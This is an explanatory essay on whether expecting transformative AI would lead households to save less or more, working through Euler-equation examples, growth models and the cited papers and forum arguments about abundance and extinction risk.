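# Saving in anticipation of transformative AI: whether households would save less or more, and how to test it

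## Two questions about saving and transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It may be years away, and it may never come. But people save for a time ten or forty years off, so their beliefs about that time can change how much they save now. Economic theory has arguments for both a fall and a rise in saving. The direction matters to savers, who will have to live on what they saved if the forecasts turn out wrong, and to everyone else, because saving pays for investment and helps to set interest rates.

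Two prominent people have reached the same conclusion about saving from opposite forecasts. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as its makers intend. He still has the 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, that he opened as an engineer at Google, but he has paid nothing into it for about ten years (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*). He thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than a decade left.

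On a podcast in January 2026, Elon Musk told listeners not to worry about saving for a retirement 10 or 20 years away. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, he reasoned that AI, robots and better energy technology would let everyone have whatever they wanted, with or without savings. On 29 October (a date given by Landymore, 2026, in *Elon Musk, Who is Hoarding Nearly a Trillion Dollars*), Musk wrote on his site X that saving for the distant future was "pointless with the advent of super intelligent abundance". He was replying to a post, quoted by Dellinger (2026) in *Elon Musk, a Guy Who Destroyed the Future for Millions*, whose writer excused some "questionable financial decisions" because abundance was coming.

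We can't infer much from either man about how people in general behave. Someone can stop paying into one account and keep saving in others, and we don't know how many people take Musk's advice. The advice was also conditional. Pavithran (2026), in *Elon Musk's bold AI prediction*, points out that in January Musk said retirement saving would be irrelevant if his predictions came true. Dellinger objects that if they don't, Musk would hardly notice, while a reader who had believed him would be poor in old age.

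### Before arrival and after it

Musk's remark conflates two questions. The first is how much people would save in a world that already had transformative AI (the post-arrival saving rate). The second is how much people change their saving today because they expect such a world (the anticipation effect). This effect occurs whether or not the expectation is correct.

The difference between the two questions is clearest in Soares's forecast. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to have a post-arrival saving rate, but he will still have gone a decade without adding to his retirement account. The questions also differ if the technology never arrives, since people may have spent years preparing for it. Varghese (2026), in *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?*, points out that ordinary workers have to decide how much to save while they are still earning. By the time they know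 what rent or healthcare will cost in retirement, they may have only a few working years left to make up a shortfall.

The two answers can have opposite signs. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy of identical households who know that transformative AI may arrive but not when. Productivity grows by 1.8 percent a year before arrival and by 30 percent a year afterwards. In one version of the model, every household gets an equal share of the AI labour regardless of its wealth. Once these households come to believe in the technology, they expect to be far richer later, so they consume more than the economy produces and run down the capital stock. Their saving rate is below zero for the first 5 to 12 years of the wait.

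The post-arrival rate follows from the same parameters. In an economy that grows steadily at rate g, capital has to grow at g too, and some of it wears out each year at rate δ. The share of output that must go into new capital is then

s = α(g + δ) / (r + δ),

where α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital and r is the return on capital after wear and tear. Maresca sets α at 0.36 and δ at 0.025. The model's steady-growth condition puts r at about 2.8 percent in the old economy and about 31 percent in the new one. The saving rate comes out at about 29 percent before anyone has heard of transformative AI and about 35 percent once it has arrived and the economy has settled down. So the same households, with the same tastes, save less than nothing in anticipation and more than they ever did afterwards.

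These magnitudes are not forecasts, because Maresca takes the odds of arrival from people who follow AI closely and notes that the average household probably believes something quite different. The difference in sign matters here because it means that nobody can infer the post-arrival rate from today's behaviour, or predict today's behaviour from a description of the world after AI.

### What counts as saving

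The saving rate is the share of income not consumed. For a whole economy, Maresca computes it as (Y − C)/Y, where Y is output and C is consumption. Official statistics include several versions of the saving rate, which can move in different directions.

The best-known measure of saving in the United States is the personal saving rate, the percentage of after-tax income that remains after outlays. The St. Louis Fed's *Personal Saving Rate* (2026) provides monthly figures back to 1959, compiled by the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). BEA's *Personal Income and Outlays, August 2026* (2026) put the rate at 4.1 percent. Outlays rose by about $191 billion that month and after-tax income by $69 billion, which lowered the rate by roughly half a percentage point. If anticipation of transformative AI had a modest effect on saving, it would be hard to detect among monthly changes of that size.

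The BEA defines private saving as personal saving plus the profits that companies keep instead of paying out. Subtracting depreciation, the wear and tear on existing capital, gives net private saving. Gross national saving also includes government saving and does not deduct depreciation. The Federal Reserve calculates personal saving from balance sheets, by subtracting the debts people added from the assets they acquired. Surveys often ask about planned saving, which may not happen.

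A study's findings can depend on which measure of saving it uses. If an AI company stops paying dividends so that it can build data centres, and its shareholders keep spending as before, personal saving falls because the shareholders' income has fallen. Private saving doesn't change, because it also counts the company's saving, which rises by the amount the shareholders lost.

Capital gains make more trouble. A household that earns 100 after tax, spends 95 and watches its shares rise by 20 has saved 5 in the official sense, though its wealth has grown by 25. If it feels rich and spends 105 instead, its official saving rate is −5 percent and it is still 15 better off than a year earlier. The reason for leaving the gain out, as BEA (2002) explains, is that it comes from putting a new price on old assets and not from producing anything. The exclusion also keeps the accounts consistent, since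 national saving then equals domestic investment plus net investment abroad. (The tax on a gain does count, as a deduction from income, so selling shares at a profit lowers measured saving.)

The national accounts don't count capital gains as saving, but households can borrow against a capital gain or treat it as a substitute for saving out of income, as the BEA acknowledges. If investors' hopes for AI push up share prices, shareholders with no opinion about AI may save less of their pay. The personal saving rate would then fall, just as it would if those shareholders had come to expect AI to bring abundance.

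### How a household chooses

Most of the theory starts from consumption smoothing, which means shifting spending from good times to bad ones so that consumption varies less than income. People do this because an extra unit of consumption is worth more when they are consuming little. If u(c) is the value a household gets from consuming c, then u′(c) is the value of one more unit. The curvature, γ, measures how fast u′ falls as c rises. The usual formula is u′(c) = c^(−γ), so doubling consumption halves the value of an extra unit when γ is 1 and quarters it when γ is 2. A household with high curvature will give up a lot to avoid uneven consumption. The inverse of curvature, 1/γ, is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily a household moves its spending between dates when the interest rate changes.

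Whether households save less or more depends a good deal on this number. Maresca, who calls it η and sets it to 1, says that at lower values saving before transformative AI arrives might rise rather than fall, even if AI labour is shared equally.

Now let the household consider saving one more unit. It gives up u′(c_t) today. Tomorrow it gets back 1 + r units, each worth u′(c_t+1), and it discounts that by a factor β because later counts for somewhat less than now. If the gain is larger than the loss it should save more, and if smaller, less. It has got the amount right when the two are equal:

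u′(c_t) = β(1 + r) E[u′(c_t+1)].

This is the Euler equation. The E stands for the average over everything the household thinks might happen, so beliefs about AI enter the equation there. A household that expects to be rich has a low u′ tomorrow and so less reason to save, while expecting to be poor has the opposite effect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, account for extinction by multiplying β by the probability of surviving to the next period, so a household that thinks extinction is likely acts like a very impatient one. The equation doesn't hold for a household that wants to spend its future income now but can't borrow. Such a household faces a borrowing constraint and consumes what it has.

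A simple example, before adding AI, is a household that lives for two periods and saves for retirement. It earns 100 in the first period and expects to earn 40 in the second. Its utility is logarithmic (γ = 1), so u′(c) = 1/c. It doesn't discount the future (β = 1), and the interest rate is zero. The Euler equation is then 1/c₁ = 1/c₂, so consumption is equal in both periods. Total income is 140, so the household consumes 70 in each period. It saves 30 in the first, a saving rate of 30 percent. In the second, it earns 40 and spends 70, a saving rate of −75 percent.

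The household above was certain that its later income would be 40. If that income will instead be either 10 or 70, with equal chances, the average is still 40, but saving 30 is no longer enough. It would leave the household with either 40 or 100 to consume later. Because 1/c rises steeply when c is low, the low outcome raises the average of 1/c more than the high outcome lowers it. Solving the Euler equation again gives saving of about 36. The extra 6 is precautionary saving, which the household holds against the risk of a low income.

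### One household and the whole economy

The household in the example can save 30 because someone else will take the 30 now and repay it later. A whole economy can save only by building something with the money or lending it abroad. Suppose every household is like this one, goods spoil if kept, and there are no foreigners. Every household wants to save 30, but total saving must be zero, so the interest rate falls until each is content to consume its 100 now and its 40 later. The Euler equation, 1/100 = (1 + r)/40, gives an r of −60 percent. The desire to save is as strong as before, but it lowers the interest rate instead of raising total saving.

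Chow and colleagues apply the same logic in the other direction. If people expect rapid growth, or extinction, they want to save less and borrow more. Where total consumption can't adjust, the interest rate has to rise until they give up the attempt. For steady growth without uncertainty the result is the Ramsey rule,

r = ρ + γg,

where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future and g is now the growth of consumption. With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, growth of 1 percent a year goes with an interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent goes with a rate of 31 percent. Total saving is the same in both. If growth is uncertain, with a lognormal distribution, the rate is lower by ½γ² times the variance of growth, which is precautionary saving again, this time in the price of a loan.

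Real economies have more room to adjust, because investment can rise or fall. Maresca's households consume extra for some years by letting the capital stock shrink. A single country can also borrow from abroad, though the world as a whole cannot. The BEA describes the gap between US gross national saving and gross domestic investment as money from foreign loans or from sales of American assets to foreigners. A shift in how much households want to save generally changes both the amount saved and the interest rate, and how much each changes depends on how easily investment responds.

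The result of everyone's saving can also differ from what each household wants. In the main version of Maresca's model, control of AI labour goes to whoever is wealthier when the technology arrives, so each household saves to get ahead of the others. Because they all do this, nobody's share changes.

A survey that asks people what they plan to save measures desired saving at the interest rate they face at the time, while national accounts record saving after interest rates and investment have adjusted. If beliefs about AI had already made millions of households less willing to save, the national saving rate might hardly have moved, and researchers would have to look to interest rates for evidence of the change.

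## What saving rates would be after transformative AI arrived

Faster growth alone would not change the saving rate much once transformative AI had arrived. In the standard growth model, raising growth from 1.8 to 30 percent a year moves the rate by a few percentage points, and the direction depends on the curvature of the utility function. Who receives the income matters much more. If machines do all the work, nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, and the saving rate in models ranges from under 5 percent to 95 percent, depending on what those owners do with it.

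### Faster growth in the standard model

In an economy with steady growth, a constant population and no foreign trade, gross saving has to pay for the growth of capital, K, and for replacing what wears out. As a share of output, Y, it is

s = (g + δ)K / Y.

Companies add capital until one more unit earns just enough to cover the return on the money invested, r, and depreciation, δ. With the usual Cobb-Douglas production function, which keeps capital's share of income α constant, that unit earns αY/K, so K/Y = α/(r + δ). Substituting this into the equation above gives s = α(g + δ)/(r + δ), the formula behind the 29 and 35 percent in Maresca's model.

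Households settle the value of r. They will hold the capital only at a return that satisfies the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + γg, so

s = α(g + δ) / (ρ + γg + δ).

Growth is in the numerator of the formula for s because a fast-growing economy has to add more capital every year. It is also in the denominator because people who expect to be much richer soon will save only if the return is high, and companies use less capital when the return is high. Differentiating with respect to g shows that the first effect is larger, and s rises with growth, only if γ is below 1 + ρ/δ.

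With Maresca's values (α = 0.36, δ = 0.025 and ρ about 0.01) the dividing line is a γ of 1.4. At exactly 1.4 the saving rate is about 26 percent at any growth rate at all. On either side of it, the results are:

| Saving rate | Growth of 1.8% | Growth of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Gross, γ = 1 | 29% | 35% |
| Gross, γ = 2 | 22% | 18% |
| Net of depreciation, γ = 1 | 15% | 33% |
| Net of depreciation, γ = 2 | 10% | 17% |

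In the γ = 1 case, the slow economy holds capital worth 6.8 years of output and has to add or replace 4.3 percent of it each year. The fast economy holds only 1.1 years of output but has to add or replace 32.5 percent. The two changes nearly cancel. (Maresca's text gives a post-arrival interest rate of about 35 percent, though the model's own equation implies 31, the value that produces this row.)

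Subtracting depreciation from both saving and output gives a net saving rate of αg/(ρ + γg + (1 − α)δ), which rises with growth whatever γ is. Replacing worn-out capital takes more than half of gross saving in the slow economy but only about 8 percent in the fast one. So the claim that high-curvature households (γ = 2) would save less after transformative AI is true of gross saving but not of net saving.

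The saving rate s is also always below capital's share of income, α, because the return r has to exceed g. Otherwise the present value of all future income would be infinite. With capital's share at 36 percent, faster growth cannot push the saving rate above 36 percent unless capital's share also rises.

### When machines can do all the work

Maresca keeps capital's share where it is by assuming that AI replaces human labour one for one and that nobody can make more of it. Most accounts of transformative AI assume the opposite, that people can build AI workers as they build any other machine. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, survey models of this kind. The simplest has output proportional to capital,

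Y = AK,

where A is the output that one unit of capital produces in a year. (A also measures how many copies of itself a machine can build in a year.) Adding capital no longer runs into a shortage of workers, so an extra machine is worth as much as the one before it.

Capital then grows at sA − δ. Rearranged, this is

s = (g + δ) / A.

An owner earns r = A − δ, so the Ramsey rule gives a growth rate of g = (A − δ − ρ)/γ. The saving rate follows the earlier formula with α equal to 1 and r + δ equal to A. Growth now depends on saving, so an economy with more patient households grows faster, whereas in the standard model technology fixes g and households adapt to it.

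Suppose a machine produces 40 percent of its own cost each year (A = 0.4), δ is 0.05 and ρ is 0.02:

| γ | Growth per year | Saving rate | Consumption per 100 of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 95% | 2 |
| 2 | 16.5% | 54% | 18.5 |
| 4 | 8.3% | 33% | 26.8 |

A saving rate of 95 percent follows from an ordinary rule. When γ is 1 and all income comes from capital, a household spends a fixed fraction ρ of its wealth each year, here 2 percent, however much the wealth earns. If 100 of capital produces 40, the household consumes 2 and saves 38, which is 95 percent of its income. After about 13 or 14 years, it consumes more than a γ = 2 household that started with the same capital.

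The saving rate gets closer to 1/γ as machines become more productive. Substituting the growth rate into the formula for s gives

s = 1/γ + [(γ − 1)δ − ρ] / (γA),

and the second term shrinks as A grows. When a machine earns back its cost many times a year, wear and impatience hardly matter to the decision. The return is then roughly A. Households let their consumption grow by 1/γ percent for every percent of return, so capital has to grow at about A/γ, and that takes a fraction 1/γ of output. With A at 4 instead of 0.4, the three saving rates are 99.5, 50 and 26 percent.

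Land and natural resources would probably keep output from being strictly proportional to capital. Trammell and Korinek put their share of income below 5 percent today, and show that with a land share of 5 percent, full automation would raise capital's share to 95 percent and multiply steady growth more than tenfold. In this case the first formula applies. With α at 0.95, growth rising from 1.8 to 24 percent, and Maresca's δ and ρ, it gives a gross saving rate of about 92 percent for γ = 1 and 49 percent for γ = 2. Faster growth alone would slightly lower the γ = 2 household's saving rate, but because capital's share also rises, the rate more than doubles.

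### Who would save when wages shrink

So far a single household has stood in for everyone. It owns all the capital, and it either lives forever or cares about its descendants as much as about itself. Real capital has particular owners, and the saving rate of the whole economy is an average over them and everybody else. If people save a fraction s_w of wage income and s_k of capital income, then

s = (1 − α)s_w + αs_k.

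As capital's share of income, α, approaches 1, the saving rate out of wages, s_w, drops out, and total saving depends on how much people save out of capital income. Trammell and Korinek find that labour's share of income could go to zero even while wages rise, for instance if machines are close but imperfect substitutes for people.

Evidence from today's economy suggests that capital owners save a lot. Trammell and Korinek cite Berg and colleagues (2018), who emphasise that people living mostly on wages save a smaller share of their income than people living mostly on capital. To take invented numbers, if workers save 5 percent of their income and capital owners save 30 percent, raising capital's share of national income from 36 to 95 percent raises the national saving rate from 14 to about 29 percent. This assumes that owners keep saving the same share when their incomes multiply, and that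 the people who own capital after AI resemble those who own it now.

In another group of models, capital owners save nothing. *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) divides life into two periods. The young do unskilled work, consume half their wages and invest the other half in machines and their own training. The old live on the returns and leave no inheritance. Machines can do the work of the young, so when machines become ten times as productive, the old get richer and the young get poorer.

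The young's wages fall from 5.10 to 2.03, while output rises from 18.11 to 22.66. The young save half their wages and no one else saves, so the saving rate drops from 14 percent to 4.5 percent. The rate is even lower at first, about 2.4 percent in the period when the machines improve, because output jumps to 51.88 and the old consume the windfall. Each later generation inherits an economy with fewer machines and fewer skills than the one before, until the decline levels off.

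Sachs and Kotlikoff use logarithmic utility, the γ = 1 case that produced the 95 percent saving rate above. The rates are not strictly comparable, because each period in their model lasts half a lifetime and they count training as saving. But most of the gap comes from different assumptions about whether the owners of capital want to have anything left when they die. An owner who saves for heirs or likes to accumulate wealth behaves more like the immortal household, while one who is spending down a pension behaves like the old in Sachs and Kotlikoff's model. We can't tell from either model how common each kind of owner would be in an economy with 30 percent growth.

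The saving rate is low because the people who save have too little income to save from. In another version of the model, with the same technology, the government takes some of the machines from the old when productivity jumps, keeps them, and pays most of the income from them to the young, who save. The combined stock of machines and skills then settles at 3.9 instead of 1.0, well above its starting level of 2.55.

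Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, find that better robots are more likely to hurt the young and later generations when the saving rate is already low. For some parameter values, small improvements in robots leave people worse off in the long run, while large ones leave them better off. Transformative AI would presumably be a large improvement, so whether it would cause the misery in the 2012 example depends on the model's parameters.

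In a more recent paper, *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, Bayraktar (2026) models households that differ in wealth and skill, rather than dividing them sharply into young savers and old spenders. These households can't insure themselves against losing their skilled status, and they can't let their wealth fall below a fixed limit. Automation changes the level and risk of their earnings, which affects precautionary saving. It also creates profits for the owners of the automating companies, but domestic households receive only part of them. A low-skilled household loses pay but may still gain overall if it owns enough shares.

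The capital stock in Bayraktar's model can rise or fall. In the pessimistic scenario, automation removes about 80 percent of low-skilled paid work, makes it harder to become skilled, and wears out older equipment faster, and few households share the profits. Capital and consumption both end up lower than without automation. They end up higher if productivity is higher, ownership is broader and equipment becomes obsolete more slowly. Changing only the assumption about skills, so that AI helps people become skilled, raises capital substantially at the same level of automation. Bayraktar compares these scenarios with current American data and places the economy near the boundary between them, but the effects of automation on skills and obsolescence are assumed, so the comparison can't establish whether capital would rise or fall.

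The gross saving rate can rise even when the capital stock falls. Bayraktar's economies don't grow, so all their gross saving goes to replacing worn-out capital, and the gross saving rate is αδ/(r + δ). The pessimistic scenario raises the depreciation rate, δ, from 6 percent to roughly 18.5 percent. If r were 10 percent in both cases, an illustrative figure, the gross saving rate would rise from 13.5 to about 23 percent even though the capital stock would be smaller. Net saving would be zero in both cases.

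### Growth forecasts that assume a saving rate

Many forecasts of growth under AI assume a saving rate instead of deriving it from households' choices, a simplification that Robert Solow introduced in the 1950s. In the standard model this has little effect on long-run growth forecasts, because saving affects how much capital there is but technology sets the growth rate. Under full automation, however, the growth rate depends on saving. With the machines of the earlier example (A = 0.4, δ = 0.05), a fixed saving rate of 20 percent gives growth of 3 percent a year. If households choose how much to save, growth is 33 percent if γ is 1 and about 8 percent if γ is 4. They would choose a saving rate of 20 percent only if γ were 11.

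In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) take the saving rate as given and work out when growth would exceed 30 percent a year. They note that actual saving might be higher, because AI could make investment more productive and concentrate wealth among people who save a lot, or lower, because households smooth their consumption.

A higher assumed saving rate can also, unexpectedly, make it harder to fund transfers from AI profits. In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi (2025) calculates how productive AI must become before governments could pay for a transfer worth 11 percent of GDP out of those profits. In the central case, AI must be 5.6 times as productive as today's automation. Automated and human tasks depend on each other in Nayebi's model, so when capital is plentiful, its share of income falls and there is less profit to tax. Halving the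 assumed saving rate would lower the threshold by about a fifth. In an appendix, Nayebi lets households choose how much to save and finds that sufficiently impatient ones hold less capital, which lowers the threshold. But that calculation is for an economy where consumption has stopped growing, so it doesn't show how much households would save during rapid growth.

One conclusion does survive when households choose. If machine productivity A keeps rising, growth itself speeds up without limit, and one might expect people to respond by saving so little that the acceleration stops. Trammell and Korinek show why they wouldn't. Let R_t be what one unit invested today is worth at time t. With constant γ, the Euler equation makes consumption grow as

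c_t / c_0 = e^(−ρt/γ) R_t^(1/γ).

When the return keeps rising exponentially, R_t grows faster than any exponential, and so does R_t raised to the power 1/γ. Households therefore want consumption to accelerate too, and they have to save enough to make that possible. The argument fails only if γ rises quickly and without limit as people get richer.

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) reach a similar result in *Data-Driven Automation*. In their model, production generates data, the data makes AI better at more tasks, and output eventually explodes in finite time. They derive this first with a fixed saving rate and then with households choosing how much to save, in which case the saving rate tends to a positive limit. Assuming a fixed saving rate may therefore be good enough for determining whether growth would explode, but may be a poor way to predict how fast the economy would grow in any given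 decade.

The most detailed model in which saving is chosen rather than fixed is *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025). Each year, a planner divides output between consumption, computer hardware, research on hardware and software, and other capital to maximize the welfare of a representative household. As AI takes over more tasks, the economy gradually approaches Y = AK. Users set the curvature of utility themselves. The model also includes a cost of investing quickly, which the simple formulas omit. If the adjustment-cost parameter were 2, for example, adding 30 percent to the capital stock in one year would cost 30 percent more than the new capital was worth. This lowers the return on saving when growth is fastest.

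Epoch AI acknowledges that a planner would invest more in research than real companies do, because companies capture only part of the benefit, and *GATE* lets users correct for this. Users can also make the planner unsure how far automation will go, which tends to reduce investment. But the model still has only one household, so it has no workers without capital or pensioners selling their shares. It can show how much an economy ought to save for that household's benefit.

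### Saving before arrival

None of these formulas applies to people who merely expect the technology, because they still live on the old return and the old wages.

Sachs and Kotlikoff also solve their model for savers who learn one period ahead that machines will improve. The saving rate after the improvement is again 4.5 percent, but beforehand it stays at 14 percent, the same as if savers knew nothing. The young still save 2.55 out of output of 18.11, but they put 1.49 into machines instead of 1.13, and 1.06 into training instead of 1.42. National accounts treat most spending on education as consumption, so official figures would show saving rising from about 6 to 8 percent of output before falling sharply.

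Total saving does not change because a higher future return has two opposing effects on these households. It makes each unit saved more rewarding, but it also lets them save less for the same consumption in old age. With logarithmic utility and no wages in old age, the two effects cancel exactly. They would not cancel if the young also expected income that they didn't have to save for, as Maresca's households do when everyone is to receive an equal share of AI labour.

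## Why expecting transformative AI could lower saving now

A household that expects transformative AI may want to save less because it expects to be much richer, or because it expects to be dead. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made both arguments in January 2023, in a forum post that grew into their paper on asset prices. People who expect to be wildly rich next year may as well spend now, while they are comparatively poor. If they expect humanity to be extinct next year, nobody will be around to use the savings. (The economist Joel Slemrod had made the second argument about nuclear war some four decades earlier.)

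Both arguments fit into the Euler equation, with the survival probability written out:

u′(c_t) = βp(1 + r) E[u′(c_t+1)].

Extinction risk lowers p, the probability of surviving to the next period. A 10 percent risk makes p equal to 0.9, which reduces the value of everything saved by a tenth. Expected growth lowers u′(c_t+1), because an extra unit of consumption matters less to a household that expects to be rich. Either belief makes the right-hand side of the equation smaller than the left. The household restores the balance by consuming more now, which lowers u′(c_t), and saving less.

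### The two arguments in numbers

The household in the earlier example earns 100 now, expects 40 later and saves 30. It has γ = 1, doesn't discount the future and faces an interest rate of zero. Suppose it comes to believe AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone before the second period. The Euler equation is then 1/c₁ = 0.9/c₂, so it plans to consume 90 percent as much later as now. Out of its total income of 140, it consumes 73.7 now and plans to consume 66.3 later, so its saving falls from 30 to 26.3.

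Now suppose the household is sure to survive, but there is a 10 percent chance that its later income will be 200 instead of 40. If it saves s, the equation is

1/(100 − s) = 0.9/(40 + s) + 0.1/(200 + s),

and the solution is about 27.4. This is a smaller cut than extinction causes, even though the household's average later income has gone up from 40 to 56. If it were certain of getting 56, it would save only 22.

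The chance of riches has so little effect because an extra unit of consumption is worth little to someone who is already rich. With saving at 27.4, the household would consume about 67 in the ordinary future and 227 in the rich one, so an extra unit is worth less than a third as much in the rich future. Chow and colleagues describe this as reweighting the probabilities by marginal utility. Here the 10 percent chance of riches gets a weight of about 3 percent, so the household still saves mostly for the future in which AI changes nothing.

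Larger probabilities give the following results, if the household can borrow at zero interest:

| Probability | Saving if the event is extinction | Saving if the event is a later income of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26.3 | 27.4 |
| 50% | 6.7 | 13.9 |
| 90% | −27.3 | −14.3 |

If the 200 were certain, the household would want to borrow 50. So nearly half of the total fall, from saving 30 to borrowing 50, comes from going from a 90 percent chance of the 200 to certainty. Someone who thinks AI will probably make everyone rich should therefore behave quite differently from someone who is sure of it.

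Both beliefs have less effect on saving when curvature (γ) is higher, because the household is less willing to risk being poor if neither outcome happens. With γ = 2, a 10 percent chance of extinction lowers saving to 28.2, and a 10 percent chance of riches lowers it to 28.3. With γ = 0.5, the figures are 22.7 and 26.7.

### Extinction and unlimited wealth

If the rich outcome is an income of 2,000 instead of 200, a 10 percent chance of it lowers saving to 26.4. As that income grows without limit, saving approaches 26.3, the same as with a 10 percent chance of extinction, because the value of an extra unit of savings in the rich outcome falls toward zero, which is its value if the household is dead.

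Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, put this into a formula for the value today of one unit of consumption h periods from now. They let T be the unknown date after which people's assets no longer affect their welfare, whether because of a disaster or because nothing is scarce. The value is

β^h u′(C_t+h) / u′(C_t)

if T has not yet come by then, and zero if it has. How good or bad life is after T makes no difference. Soares expects extinction and Musk expects abundance, but in this formula both are simply predicting an early T.

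The forum post contains a numerical model with much the same property. The annual chance that transformative AI arrives starts at 2 percent and rises to 4 percent. When it arrives, it either kills everyone or raises growth from 1.8 to 30 percent a year. The model's 30-year interest rate is 2.8 percent with no prospect of AI, 5.8 percent if any AI that arrives is sure to be safe, and 6.3 percent if it is sure to be fatal. Ten years of 30 percent growth multiply consumption by almost 14 and, with γ = 1, divide the value of an extra unit of consumption by the same number, so over three decades a boom reduces the value of savings almost as much as extinction does.

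The two beliefs differ more for a household that expects to be five times richer than for one that expects to be hundreds of times richer. They also differ in what they imply for heirs. In the Mercatus Center's podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said that expecting to die removes the reason to save only for people who don't want to leave an inheritance. That exception applies to ordinary deaths, since a parent with a fatal illness may go on saving for the children, but not to extinction, which would kill the children too.

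### When the household can't borrow

A household with an income of 100 now that is certain of 200 later would like to consume 150 in each period, so it needs to borrow 50 now. A bank would have to accept a forecast about AI as security. If no bank will, the household consumes its 100 and saves nothing. Its saving still falls by 30, but it would have fallen by 80 if the household could borrow.

The borrowing constraint doesn't matter at modest probabilities, because a household can save less without taking out a loan. In this example, the constraint starts to bind when the household puts its chance of becoming rich above 75 percent, or the chance of extinction above 60 percent.

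Borrowing limits matter much sooner for young people. A worker who earns 100 now and expects to earn 140 later, even without AI, already wants to borrow 20. If nobody will lend it, the worker saves nothing. Learning that AI might bring riches makes the worker want to borrow more, but saving stays at zero. Anticipating AI should therefore reduce saving most among people who are paying into a pension or have savings they can run down.

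Borrowing doesn't always mean saving less. Someone who borrows 50 and buys shares with it has saved as much as before. A commenter under *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a forum reply to Chow and colleagues, knew many investors who expected transformative AI soon. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and the EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, that prices already reflect public information.) These investors liked cheap 30-year mortgages, but they were also buying shares in AI companies.

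### Whether the riches arrive and what they buy

The growth argument applies to a household only if it expects a share of the growth. If there is a 10 percent chance of an AI boom, and only a 50 percent chance that the household would benefit from it, the household saves 28.8 instead of 27.4. This assumes that a household that is left out keeps its old income of 40, but it may well end up with less. The forum reply mentions people who lose their jobs to AI and get no share of the prosperity. Extra savings would be worth more to them than before.

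Chow and colleagues have two answers to the problem of unequal gains. The first is that investors influence asset prices roughly in proportion to their wealth, so even if only a small elite becomes very rich, its wish to spend early will largely determine the interest rate. That is reasonable as a point about interest rates, but it doesn't give everyone else a reason to save less. The second is that growth of 30 percent a year would be impossible without benefits across the whole economy. But those benefits needn't reach every household, and in Sachs and Kotlikoff's model of smart machines the young become poorer while output rises.

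Chow and colleagues also consider households that can't borrow or insure against losing income. In the simplest case, faster growth raises the interest rate by as much as in the Ramsey rule, but the rate is lower at every growth rate because of the income risk facing whichever household most wants to save. This case assumes that a household's income risk is unrelated to the state of the economy, which would be false if AI produced growth by displacing workers.

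Even people who get rich may want more. The paper gives the extreme example of someone who cares only about consuming more than the average person. If AI raises everyone's consumption equally, an extra unit of consumption is worth as much to this person as before, so the only reason left to save less is the risk of extinction.

New and better goods could have a similar effect. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, imagines goods that stay the same price but greatly improve. A dollar would then buy more enjoyment in the future than it does now, and people would want to save more. In the usual formula, however, this depends on curvature. If quality rises by a factor q, the value of spending another dollar becomes

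q^(1−γ) c^(−γ).

If γ is below 1, better quality makes an extra dollar more valuable, as Decker says. If γ is 1, quality doesn't affect the dollar's value. If γ is 2, doubling the quality halves the dollar's value, because the household is already well supplied.

Entirely new goods are harder to fit into this formula because they can give people something to spend on when they have had enough of everything else. A commenter under *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* thought new goods had slowed the fall in the value of extra consumption in the past without stopping it, and expected the same after AI. Another suggested longer lives might be an exception. If AI made it possible to buy another century of life, even a very rich person could want more money, depending on the price.

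The growth argument also changes if savings earn more in the rich future. So far, each unit saved has returned one unit in every future. Suppose instead that the household's savings multiply by five in the future where its income does. With γ = 1, it goes back to saving exactly 30, because the extra income makes each unit of consumption worth a fifth as much, but each unit saved returns five. With γ = 0.5, saving rises to about 38, and with γ = 2 it falls to 28.5. So someone who expects AI abundance has less reason to cut saving if they hold shares that would soar with it than if they keep their money in the bank.

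### Would people facing doom spend their money?

Chow and colleagues illustrate the extinction argument with someone who thinks humanity has a 50 percent chance of being extinct next year, and who otherwise expects the same income as now. At an interest rate of zero, borrowing $10 costs this person only $5 on average, because half the time nobody will be left to repay it. Borrowing would remain attractive until the rate reached 100 percent.

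Several readers didn't believe people would act this way. In the LessWrong comments on *AGI and the EMH*, one of them compared the situation to a card game. A player who can win only by drawing one particular card should play as if they will draw it, because otherwise they lose however they play. By the same logic, people should plan for the future in which humanity survives.

The commenter gave the example of Alice and Bob, who agree that there is a 50 percent chance of the Earth exploding tomorrow. Bob offers Alice $1 million today for her $1.5 million holiday home, which she would hand over the day after tomorrow. The commenter was inclined to think this a bad deal for Alice, because the money is no use to her if the world ends, and she is $500,000 poorer if it doesn't. On the other view, she gains $250,000 on average, because she gives up the home only if the world survives.

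Unlike a player in the card game, who gets nothing from a game that is already lost, Alice would enjoy whatever she consumed before the explosion. But she has only one day to enjoy a million dollars. In the Euler equation, u′(c_t) drops steeply as she spends more, so another dollar is soon worth more to her in the future, even though she may not live to see it. Another commenter similarly said that the things they most valued and didn't already have, such as a long life or seeing their grandchildren, were impossible to buy early.

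In a further reply, Alice has more time. She has $5 million, counting her future income, and plans to spend $100,000 a year for 50 years. She then learns that the world has a 50 percent chance of ending in five years. With logarithmic utility and no interest, her best plan is to spend $182,000 a year for the first five years and $91,000 a year after that. Spending $550,000 a year for the first five years would leave her worse off than keeping her original plan.

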